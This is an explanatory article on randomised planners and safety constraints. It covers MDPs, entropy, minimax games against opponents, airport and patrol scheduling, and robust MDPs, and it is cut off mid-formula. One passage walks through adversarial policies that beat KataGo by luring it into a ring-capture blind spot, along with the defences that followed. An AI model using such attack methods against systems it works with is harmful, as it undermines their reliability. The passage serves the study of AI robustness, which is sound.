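# Randomised planners and safety constraints: why unpredictable behaviour is wanted and how to keep it safe

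## Planners, policies and safe sets

A planner is a procedure that chooses what an agent does next, where the agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software. For example, a car's navigation system takes a map, a position and a destination and returns a route. Some planners pick one action at a time, and others lay out a whole plan before the agent moves. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) explains that roboticists use "planning" to mean the problem of moving a body through space without hitting anything, as in the classic puzzle of getting a piano from one room to another, while AI researchers more often mean finding a sequence of discrete steps, such as the turns that solve a Rubik's cube. *Planners* (LaValle, 2020) also counts a person who works out by hand a plan that covers every situation as a planner.

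Most planners make the same choice whenever they meet the same situation. A randomised planner chooses at random, with probabilities that its designer controls. One reason to randomise is security. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) mentions a robot that varies its paths during a mission so that an observer finds them hard to predict. The robot's designer is then responsible for every path it might take, including the rare ones.

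### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and a table of transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), each giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A commuter at a bus stop at ten past eight faces a similar problem. Her state is her location and the time, her actions are to wait or to walk, and her chance of reaching the office by half past depends on where she is now, not on how she got there.

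A policy is a rule that assigns to each situation either an action or a probability for each action. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" is a deterministic policy. Tossing a coin every noon to decide between two cafés is a randomised policy. Control engineers use other names for a policy, such as "feedback controller" or "control law".

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as one drive to work recorded turn by turn. The policy and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each trajectory is, so randomness can come from either. A driver whose policy fixes one action for each state will still produce many different trajectories on an icy road, because the car skids differently each time, but anyone who knows the policy and can see the car can predict what the driver will do next. A randomised planner adds randomness to the choice of action.

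Randomising step by step is mathematically equivalent to randomising all at once. Grand-Clément cites a variant of Kuhn's theorem, a result from game theory, by which assigning action probabilities to every possible history amounts to choosing a probability distribution over whole trajectories, provided the distribution respects the transition probabilities. A delivery robot that tosses a coin at each junction can therefore behave exactly like one that picks its complete route at random at the depot.

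### Safe sets and constraints

The safe set is the collection of states or whole trajectories that the designer allows. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose safe set is the lane.

A system that is inside the safe set now may still be unable to stay there. Take a car doing 50 km/h with a long wall three metres ahead. It hasn't hit anything yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash. A state like this, where no harm has happened yet but no available action can guarantee avoiding it, is unrecoverable. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, address this problem using invariance. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. Staying safe over time then means finding a control invariant set wholly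 within the designer's limits and keeping the system in it. If the car's brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so the invariant set excludes every state at that speed with the wall any closer. The definition requires only one action that keeps the system inside the set, so other actions available in the same state may take it out.

Designers write their limits as hard or soft constraints. A hard constraint must hold in every possible run, such as the rule that a train must never enter a stretch of track that another train occupies. A soft constraint must hold with a stated probability or on average, such as a bus company's promise that 95% of its buses will arrive within five minutes of the timetable.

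Let c be a number that is positive whenever the system breaks the requirement. Brunke and colleagues write the hard version as c ≤ 0 at every step. The probabilistic version is Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, for some p below 1, and it becomes the hard version at p = 1. The average version limits the expected total over a run, E[Σ c] ≤ d, where d is the limit and c is now an amount added up over the steps. Brunke and colleagues treat probabilistic constraints as a separate level and use "soft" only for limits on the average and for penalties, which let the planner break the requirement but make its objective worse when it does. Papers differ in what they mean by "soft constraint", and the difference matters because a penalty alone doesn't guarantee any particular rate of success.

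A safety probability must also specify the period it covers. The formula of Brunke and colleagues applies at each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a stricter form for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns its policy by trial and error. The trajectory must stay in the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. If a system has an independent 99% chance of being safe at each of 100 steps, it has only about a 37% chance of completing the whole run without a violation.

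How strict a constraint should be depends mostly on whether the agent can recover from violating it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, and finds soft ones suitable for slips that the system can correct, such as briefly going slightly over a target speed. Hard constraints need an accurate model and make the agent more cautious, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common way to handle this last problem, which is to let the planner exceed each limit by some amount ε and add to its objective a penalty that grows with ε. For a well-behaved (convex) class of problems, a steep enough penalty ensures that the planner exceeds a limit only when it cannot keep them all.

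### Why planners are deterministic by default

To compare policies, a planner needs one number to maximise. In most of the theory this is the discounted return, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the planner sees the full state, the sets of states and actions are finite, and the transition probabilities are known and fixed. Then some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state achieves the highest return of any policy. Grand-Clément presents this as part of the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", and Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, trace it to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960.

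Randomising cannot raise a planner's expected return above v(s), the expected return from starting in state s and taking the best action at every step. Each action a in s has a worth q(a), which is the expected reward it brings now plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. A planner that takes a with probability π(a) gets the weighted average Σ π(a)q(a), which cannot exceed the largest q(a). For example, if one action is worth 10 and another 7, mixing them 60 to 40 gives 8.8. Randomising at the first step and acting optimally afterwards therefore yields at most v(s). By the same argument, randomising at the second step as well cannot raise the return, nor can randomising at the third, and so on. Discounting shrinks the contribution of later steps towards zero, so the limit holds for any way of randomising, even one that depends on the past.

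Grand-Clément works through a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise; the other action has these odds reversed. A policy that takes the first action with probability x reaches the good state with probability (2p − 1)x + (1 − p). This is linear in x, so the best choice is x = 1 if p is above ½ and x = 0 if p is below ½. The line is flat only when p = ½, and then every mixture is equally good. When actions tie like this, a planner can randomise between them without losing performance, and when they nearly tie, it loses only a little.

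Because of the theorem, theorists and engineers tend to leave randomness out. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) considers only deterministic policies, on the ground that randomising brings no advantage in maximising utility. There are also practical objections. Grand-Clément gives the example of a medical policy that maps a patient's condition to a treatment. If the policy is randomised, the choice of treatment depends partly on a random number generator, which is awkward to explain to the doctors who must carry it out.

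But one of the theorem's conditions is that the agent can see the full state, and real robots often can't. Montúfar and colleagues give a maze in which two cells look identical to the agent's sensors, but the agent should go east in one and west in the other. A fixed rule without memory picks the same direction in both, so the agent circles for ever without reaching the reward. Choosing between east and west at random gets it there eventually. Memory can also help, since the agent may be able to tell the two cells apart from what it sensed earlier. The case for randomness in this maze therefore rests partly on the agent having no memory. Anyone who wants a randomised planner should be able to name the condition that fails in their problem, or a goal that the reward leaves out.

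### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

A designer who does randomise needs to know how much. The standard measure is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced to describe sources of messages. If a random choice has n possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

with the convention that an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

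Shannon derived the formula from three conditions that a measure of uncertainty should meet. It should change smoothly with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. If a choice is split into two stages, the total should equal the entropy of the first stage plus the entropy of the second multiplied by the probability that it takes place. Only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets all three conditions. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for n outcomes it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all are equally likely. The formula applies to a single action, to a choice of route or, as in the work of Savas and colleagues, to whole trajectories.

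### A courier robot with three routes

Consider a courier robot that carries parcels from a depot to a customer, many times over, by one of three routes.

| Route | Travel time | Chance of a crash per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | none |
| B | 11 minutes | none |
| C | 14 minutes | 2% (the route runs along a drop) |

There may also be an opponent, meaning anyone who gains by predicting what the planner will do and acting on the prediction. Here, the opponent can wait for the robot on one of the routes.

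If the robot always takes route A, its mean travel time is 10 minutes and the entropy of its choice is 0 bits. If it picks each route with probability one third, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the maximum for three routes. Shannon's rule for choices made in stages gives the same figure. The choice between A and "not A" at odds of one to two has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and the even choice between B and C, which arises two thirds of the time, adds 0.67 bits (the total is 1.58 before rounding). Choosing at random also raises the mean travel time to (10 + 11 + 14)/3, or about 11.67 minutes, and the chance of a crash from zero to about 0.67% per trip.

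The robot can use all three routes and still be easy to predict. If it chooses route A with probability 90% and each of the other two with probability 5%, the entropy is only 0.57 bits, and a guess of "route A" is right nine times out of ten. The mean travel time is then 10.25 minutes.

If only travel time matters, the theorem implies that the robot should always take route A. Each route has a fixed travel time, and any random mixture of routes takes the weighted average of those times, so no mixture is faster than A. The risk of a crash is a further reason to avoid C. This reasoning fails when there is an opponent, because how good route A is then depends on how often the robot takes it.

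## How an opponent exploits a predictable planner

Suppose the opponent in the courier example can wait on one route per trip and catches the robot whenever they pick the same one. If the robot always takes route A, the opponent can watch a few trips, then wait on A and catch it every time.

The theorem in favour of deterministic policies would still apply if the opponent also had a fixed habit. If the opponent waits on A four days out of five and on B on the fifth, whatever the robot does, the robot should take C every time (leaving aside the drop). Randomising helps when the opponent adapts to the robot, or when the designer knows too little about the opponent to rule that out.

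### The three-route game

Suppose the robot takes routes A, B and C with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. An opponent who knows these probabilities waits on the likeliest route and catches the robot with a probability equal to the largest of the three. Because the three add up to 1, the largest is at least one third, and it equals one third only when all three are the same. If the robot chooses uniformly, the opponent therefore catches it on one trip in three on average, even if they have read its program, as long as they can't see which route was drawn before deciding where to wait.

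In minimax reasoning, the designer works out the worst an opponent could do against each policy, then chooses the policy whose worst case is least bad.

An opponent who chooses where to wait at random, with equal probabilities, catches the robot on one trip in three whatever it does. The robot can also keep the rate from rising above one third, so the two sides' best guarantees are equal. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is always true in a game with finitely many options where one side's loss is the other's gain, provided that both sides may randomise.

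### When the routes carry different losses

A uniform choice was best because an ambush caused the same loss on every route. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 on route A, 2 on B and 4 on C, perhaps because C is far from help. If the robot takes a route with probability p and an ambush there causes a loss of L, an opponent who waits on that route inflicts an expected loss of pL. The table shows this expected loss for three policies.

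| Probabilities of A, B, C | Opponent waits on A | Opponent waits on B | Opponent waits on C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.58 bits |
| 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.38 bits |

Against the uniform policy, the opponent waits on C and inflicts a loss of 1.33 per trip. Always taking A loses only 1, so a robot that randomises in the wrong proportions can do worse than one that doesn't randomise at all.

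The best mixture makes the opponent indifferent between the routes, so pL has the same value v on each. Each p is then v/L, and since the probabilities add up to 1, v(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 1. This gives v = 4/7, or about 0.57, and probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. No policy can do better, because to push the loss below 4/7 on all three routes, the robot would have to lower all three probabilities, and they would no longer add up to 1.

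This mixture has less entropy than the uniform one, so the robot is easier to predict, and a guess of "route A" is right 57% of the time instead of 33%. The robot still loses less, because most of the correct guesses are for the route where an ambush does the least damage. It also arrives sooner, in 10.9 minutes on average instead of 11.7. If the designer bans route C because of the drop, the robot should take A two thirds of the time and B one third, and the expected loss from ambushes rises to 0.67.

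### Known and unknown aims

To compute such a mixture, the designer needs to know what the opponent can do and how bad each outcome would be. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (2006), consider planners whose designers know neither. In one example, a team of drones watches over a humanitarian crisis, where people on the ground might attack food convoys, harm refugees or shoot at the drones. Since the designers can't model the threat, the method maximises the entropy of the policy while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum.

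Instead of modelling the opponent's aims, the researchers assume that the opponent can tell what state the agent is in and knows its policy, whether from long observation or from spying. These assumptions are pessimistic, since a less well-informed opponent generally does the agent less harm. Only the agent's next random choice remains hidden, so the researchers measure unpredictability by adding up the entropy of the choice at each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state.

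The case for entropy rests on a result from information theory. The entropy of a random choice, in bits, is a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the robot on route A?", that someone needs to identify its outcome. A uniform choice among three routes has an entropy of 1.58 bits and takes 1.67 questions on average. The 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 mixture has an entropy of 1.38 bits and takes 1.43. Higher entropy therefore makes the opponent do more work to identify the route, whatever they plan to do with the answer.

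But entropy gives every correct guess the same weight, so in the game with unequal losses, maximising it leads to the uniform policy and a loss of 1.33. A designer who knows roughly what is at stake on each route should use that knowledge, but it has to rank the routes correctly. If the designer mixes routes on the assumption that the losses are 1, 2 and 4, and the loss on C is really 8, the worst expected loss is 1.14, compared with 2.67 for a uniform policy. If the true losses are 4, 2 and 1, the same mixture loses 2.29 per trip, compared with 1.33 for uniform. Maximising entropy is therefore the more cautious choice when the designer can't rank the routes. Partial knowledge also helps. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that a designer who is sure the opponent cannot strike in some state can drop the demand for randomness there.

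### Airport checkpoints and robot patrols

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to watch every inbound road and every terminal. If they had kept to a fixed timetable, an attacker could have learned it and planned around it. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software that draws up randomised schedules for the police. They began using it on a trial basis for road checkpoints in August 2007, and for dog patrols that November.

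ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before responding. The police are the leader and the attacker is the follower. If the police have two checkpoints to place, they choose a pair of roads, and the attacker chooses one road or doesn't attack. Each combination of choices has one payoff for the police and another for the attacker, which depend on factors such as how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker and how much damage an attack would do. Because the police don't know whom they face, the model includes several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. A solver then finds the probability with which the police should choose each pair of roads to maximise their expected payoff, assuming every type of attacker responds in its own best interest.

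Unlike the courier's game, this one doesn't assume that one side's loss is the other's gain, and this means that the leader can benefit from being watched. Pita and colleagues illustrate the point with a small game. The leader chooses X or Y and the follower chooses left or right, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

X is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If both choose at the same moment, the leader plays X, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to choosing between X and Y by a fair coin toss, the follower expects ½ from left and 1 from right. The follower therefore chooses right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. A police force that lets attackers see how it patrols may likewise steer them towards a less harmful target or deter them.

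The police can override ARMOR's schedules, since they know about local constraints that the model leaves out. Overrides can make the schedules predictable again, so the software warns them when they repeatedly schedule a low-probability option or forbid a high-probability one. The deployment is good evidence that a police force can work with computed random schedules. It is much harder to establish whether the schedules prevent attacks, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one prove little.

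Noa Agmon, Sarit Kraus and Gal Kaminka studied a version of this problem for robots in *Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings* (2008). Their robots circle a closed area, and an intruder who knows the patrol scheme needs some time to get through the perimeter. A single probability, p, governs how the robots move at each step, and an algorithm finds the p that maximises the chance of detecting the intruder at the weakest point.

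In a case small enough to solve by hand, one robot patrols a ring of five posts, and an intruder needs three time steps to get in. If the robot always moves clockwise, it visits the next three posts in that time but not the one it has just left, so an intruder who starts there always succeeds. Suppose instead that the robot steps clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise otherwise. With p = 1/2, it reaches each neighbouring post within three steps with probability 5/8 and each of the two far posts with probability 3/8, so an intruder who picks a far post has a 37.5% chance of being caught. Setting p = 1/3 improves on this uniform policy by raising the lowest capture probability to 11/27, or about 41%. No value of p does better, and only the mirror image, p = 2/3, does as well.

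*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that randomises both its opening set-up and its moves in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of forty pieces from the other. A match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, directly tested whether randomised play works against an observant opponent. The researchers paid him to play the program twenty times over three weeks, with a bonus for each win or draw. They told him that it would not adapt to his play, so he could look for weaknesses and return to them. Ataraxos won fifteen games, drew four and lost one.

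The result supports the minimax argument, since Niemeijer could learn about a fixed policy and still could not beat it. But twenty games are few to learn from, and a computer adversary can play a million, as one did in Go.

### The attack on KataGo: predictability and blind spots

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary over about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network on any position. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that made 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough to outplay the best humans. Even with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on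 good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revises this estimate only one move before the capture.

The adversary exploited a blind spot in KataGo, a class of positions that the network misjudges, rather than its predictability. Sokota and colleagues explain that nothing is hidden in Go, so a player only has to find a move that leads to the best position. A perfect player could announce its moves in advance and lose nothing. KataGo is also not fully predictable, because its search has a random element and it draws its final move from a probability distribution. The adversary predicted these moves inaccurately,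 since it modelled KataGo as playing without any search.

Human play confirms that the attack doesn't depend on predicting individual moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without help from a computer or access to the bot's network. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

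More randomness in KataGo's choice of moves might disrupt an attacker who had memorised an exact sequence. It would not fix the blind spot, because the program would still choose among moves that its network rates highly, and the network overrates the moves that lead into the trap. Similarly, choosing at random among three routes doesn't help a courier robot if all three cross a collapsed bridge that its map still shows as intact.

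Randomising between different programs is more promising. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero. If a coin toss before each game chose between the two programs, and these rates held, the adversary would win about 52% of its games, compared with 97% against KataGo alone. But mixing planners helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. The human expert beat Leela Zero with the same trick, so an attacker who trained against both programs could probably find a weakness they share.

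KataGo's developers tried the obvious repair, which was to train the program against the ring attack. They began starting 0.08% of practice games from positions where the attack was under way, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that made 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move.

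In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others. One alternated nine rounds of training between attacker and defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each defended program beat it at 65,536 search steps per move.

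| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but new attacks still succeed, often through a variation on the same ring trick so slight that a human would hardly notice it. They suspect that the program's experience is too narrow because it practises only against a copy of itself, and suggest training it against a varied population of opponents or updating it while attackers are still probing it.

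The weakness was still being discussed in August 2026, when the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He described the method but did not report a test of it against the newest versions.

A hand-written rule can fix one weakness and create another. An earlier adversary had tricked KataGo, when it played without search, into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbade early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But in some positions passing is the only good move, and there the rule forced KataGo to play on and lose stones. Another adversary learned to set up those positions.

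Designers of driving planners face the same choice of remedies. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) turn a model of ordinary traffic into an adversary that learns which one or two cars should misbehave to cause the most trouble. They then freeze the adversary and train the planner against it, penalising the planner for straying too far from its normal driving. The planner did well on benchmarks of both ordinary and difficult traffic. Given the results in Go, anyone who relies on a planner trained this way should also train a fresh adversary against the finished version.

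### How an opponent regains predictability

Good probabilities protect a planner only while the opponent cannot learn the outcome of the draw. Long observation is harmless by itself, since the minimax guarantee already assumes that the opponent knows the probabilities. It becomes dangerous when the choices depend on one another. Suppose a dispatcher forbids a robot to take the same one of three routes twice in a row. Each route still gets a third of the trips, but an opponent who saw yesterday's trip can rule out one route and catch the robot half the time. A safety filter can create a similar pattern if it replaces many different proposals with the same safe action. The remedy is to make each draw independent of the earlier ones, and to look for patterns in both the planner's proposals and the robot's final actions, after all overrides and corrections.

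An opponent may also see the first part of a trip. Suppose that route A leaves the depot by the north gate and routes B and C by the south gate, and that the opponent can watch the gates and still reach any route in time. If the robot chooses uniformly among the three routes, the opponent knows it is on A when it leaves by the north gate and has an even chance of guessing between B and C otherwise. The catch rate doubles, from one third to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. The robot should stop using route A, since taking it reveals the robot's route at the gate, and toss a coin between B and C, which lowers the rate to one half.

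Delaying the random choice until the last fork doesn't stop an opponent who watches the robot and moves to ambush it. Randomising at each junction produces the same movements, with the same probabilities, as drawing a whole route at the depot, so the opponent learns just as much by watching. A late draw does protect against someone who steals the plan from the robot's memory. To protect against a watcher, the designer needs routes that separate late, so that the robot has passed the point of ambush before the opponent can get there.

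Airport checkpoints have a similar weakness. ARMOR's model assumes that the attacker knows the probability of each checkpoint arrangement but not which one was chosen that day. Someone who can drive past the checkpoints in the morning and attack at noon knows that too. The police would then have to move the checkpoints faster than such an attacker can act.

An opponent can also attack the random numbers. Most software uses a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the formula and the seed can reproduce every future choice. If the courier robot takes its seed from the clock, to the nearest second, and the opponent knows the day but not the time, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, or 16.4 bits of uncertainty. Each trip by one of three equally likely routes reveals up to 1.58 bits. After about eleven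 trips, an opponent who has tried all the seeds on a laptop will have very few left that fit, and a few more trips will usually identify the right one. Measuring the entropy of the routes would not reveal this weakness, because the route frequencies still look uniform.

The remedy is a cryptographic generator with a long seed taken from physical noise. Such a generator is designed so that past outputs don't help anyone compute future ones. Modern operating systems supply both the generator and the seed. Robots in a fleet need separate seeds, or an opponent can watch one to predict another. Engineers often fix the seed during testing so that they can repeat a run, but leaving it fixed in the finished product undoes the randomisation.

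Finally, an opponent can keep trying. The uniform policy limits the chance of an ambush to one third per trip, but over ten trips the chance of at least one ambush is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. If the opponent needs only one success and loses nothing by failing, randomising only delays that success, which comes on the third trip on average.

The opponent is no longer certain to succeed if a failed ambush can lead to discovery. If half of failed ambushes do, then on each trip the opponent succeeds with probability one third, is discovered with probability one third, and otherwise tries again, so the chance of success before discovery is one half. If every failed ambush leads to discovery, that chance falls to one third. Someone attacking a software agent may be able to run it thousands of times unnoticed, so its operator has to limit the attempts or detect them. If the operator can do neither,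 the opponent will eventually get the worst draw the policy allows, and the only protection is to exclude from the draw any option whose worst outcome the operator could not accept.

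## Whether randomness protects against errors in the model

Even without an opponent, a planner can fail because its model is wrong. Savas and colleagues mention robustness to changes in the transition probabilities as a reason to randomise an agent's paths. The usual argument is that a deterministic planner always takes the option its model ranks first, however small the margin. If the courier robot's model estimates 10 minutes for route A and 10.1 for route B, the robot takes A on every trip. If a bridge on A has collapsed and the map doesn't show it, every trip fails.

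The narrow margin between the two routes does no harm by itself. If both estimates are within half a minute of the truth, the route that looks faster is at most a minute slower than the other. The danger is a large error in the estimate for the favoured route. Large errors are more likely there than elsewhere, because a planner that picks the lowest of many estimated times tends to pick one that is too low.

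### Two doors

Suppose a robot has one attempt to leave a room with two doors. One door is locked, and the robot's model doesn't show which. If the robot always tries the left door, it fails when that door is locked, so its worst-case chance of success is 0. The same is true if it always tries the right door. If it tries the left door with probability x, its worst-case chance is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is largest at x = 1/2. Choosing by coin toss therefore gives it a 50% chance whichever door is locked.

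This works only if the door is already locked or unlocked before the coin is tossed. A caretaker who locked it last night can't have responded to this morning's toss. If a door could lock itself as the robot approached, the worst-case chance of getting through would be 0 again, as it is against an opponent who sees the result of the toss.

The coin improves only the worst case. If each door is equally likely to be the locked one, always trying the left door also succeeds half the time. If the left door is locked only 10% of the time, always trying it succeeds 90% of the time, and the coin still gives 50%. So the coin is useful when the designer has no reliable probabilities, but it can lower the success rate when good ones are available.

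Suppose a fleet of a hundred robots faces two doors, only one of which leads out. If they all try the left door, either all of them get out or none do. If each robot tosses a coin to choose a door, about fifty get out. But the designer can get exactly fifty out without randomness by sending half of them to each door.

The coin does not help with a hard constraint either. If the wrong door opens onto a stairwell, a robot that chooses by coin flip will go down the stairs half the time, whichever door is the wrong one.

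Often a robot can try again, and then what it remembers matters more than the coin. Grand-Clément returns to the example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other has the odds reversed. Suppose now that p is either 0 or 1, that the designer doesn't know which, and that the agent comes back to the start after each attempt. Each visit to the good state earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case returns are:

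| Policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Same action every time | 0 |
| New coin toss every time | 2.37 |
| Fixed first action, then whichever action works | 3.84 |
| Coin toss first, then whichever action works | 4.29 |

An agent that learns from its first attempt needs the coin only for that attempt, where it adds 0.45.

When a wrong first attempt would be dangerous, the planner may be able to wait for more information instead. *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (2020) describes a driving planner that must go ahead of another car or yield to it. The planner measures its uncertainty about the other car's manoeuvre by computing the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to each possibility. If the entropy is high, it can keep to a neutral trajectory that leaves both choices open while it gathers more information. Once the entropy falls below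 a threshold, it commits to one choice, which it does not pick at random. *Delayed-Decision Motion Planning in the Presence of Multiple Predictions* (2025) derives a similar delay from a maximum-entropy formulation and reports tests in simulation and on a mobile robot.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP extends the two-door problem to many states and steps. The designer replaces the single table of transition probabilities P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every table that the data leave plausible. The aim is then to find the policy π with the best worst-case return,

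max over π of (min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)),

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π if P is the true table. The set can come from confidence intervals around observed frequencies. If the designer's method produces a set that contains the true table with probability 95%, the policy achieves its computed worst-case return with at least that probability.

Whether the best policy randomises depends on how the possible errors are linked. Suppose roadworks would add 30 minutes to the courier's route A (normally 10 minutes) or route B (11 minutes), and the city has one road crew. Always taking A can take up to 40 minutes, and always taking B up to 41. A coin toss between them averages 25.5 minutes wherever the crew is working. If the city has two crews, both routes may be affected at once, and the coin toss then averages 40.5 minutes, while always taking A still takes at most 40.

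Choosing randomly between routes A and B is a hedge when there is one crew, because the situation that is worst for A is not the worst for B. If there are two crews, the same situation is worst for both routes, so the robot should take whichever route does better in it.

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the transitions for each state-action pair can vary independently of all the others. Such a set always includes a table in which every action turns out as badly as it can. The worst case of a mixture is then the weighted average of the actions' worst cases, so mixing gains nothing, just as when the probabilities are known. A deterministic policy is therefore always good enough, as in the two-crew case. In the two-door problem, an sa-rectangular set would include the possibility that both doors are locked.

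A set is s-rectangular if errors in different states vary independently but errors for the actions within one state may be linked, as they are with one crew. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) summarises the known results that memoryless deterministic policies suffice for sa-rectangular sets and memoryless randomised policies suffice for s-rectangular sets that are convex. A set is convex if any blend of two tables in the set is also in the set.

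A deterministic policy can be optimal even when errors in the model are linked. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites several s-rectangular models in which this holds under extra conditions. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves it for a model in which all transitions depend on a few shared factors that vary independently of one another.

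When randomness helps, the best mixture may be uneven. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, either fixed action has a worst-case return of 0, while taking the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, guarantees about 0.85. If k unknown numbers describe the uncertainty at a state, mixing at most k + 1 actions is enough, so a single unknown number requires at most two. A designer who randomises only for robustness therefore has no reason to spread the choice over every available action.

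Engineers often like sa-rectangular sets because they are easy to compute with, but choosing one determines in advance whether randomness can help. It's better to ask first whether the errors are linked. They may even be linked across states, for example if one wrong friction coefficient affects every bend in the road. In that case the best policy may need memory, and even computing the worst case of a given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

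### Rewarding entropy

Many designers of learned planners skip the uncertainty set and instead pay the planner to be random. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

E[Σ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of the choice of action in state sₜ and the weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. This literature uses natural logarithms, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 instead of 1.

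The best policy under this objective takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α), where q(a) is the action's worth, including future entropy bonuses. For two actions worth 10 and 7, α = 1 gives probabilities of 95% and 5%, and α = 3 gives 73% and 27%. For actions worth 10 and 9.9, α = 1 gives about 52% and 48%. A small error in an estimate therefore shifts the probabilities only slightly, whereas it might make a deterministic planner switch to a different action.

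Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved an exact result for errors in the reward. If the policy gives every action some probability, the entropy-regularised objective equals the worst-case total reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. The worst alteration adds −log π(a) to the reward for action a, so it adds least to the actions that the policy takes most often.

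Their result for errors in the transition probabilities is weaker. It requires a positive reward r, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic one,

(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a),

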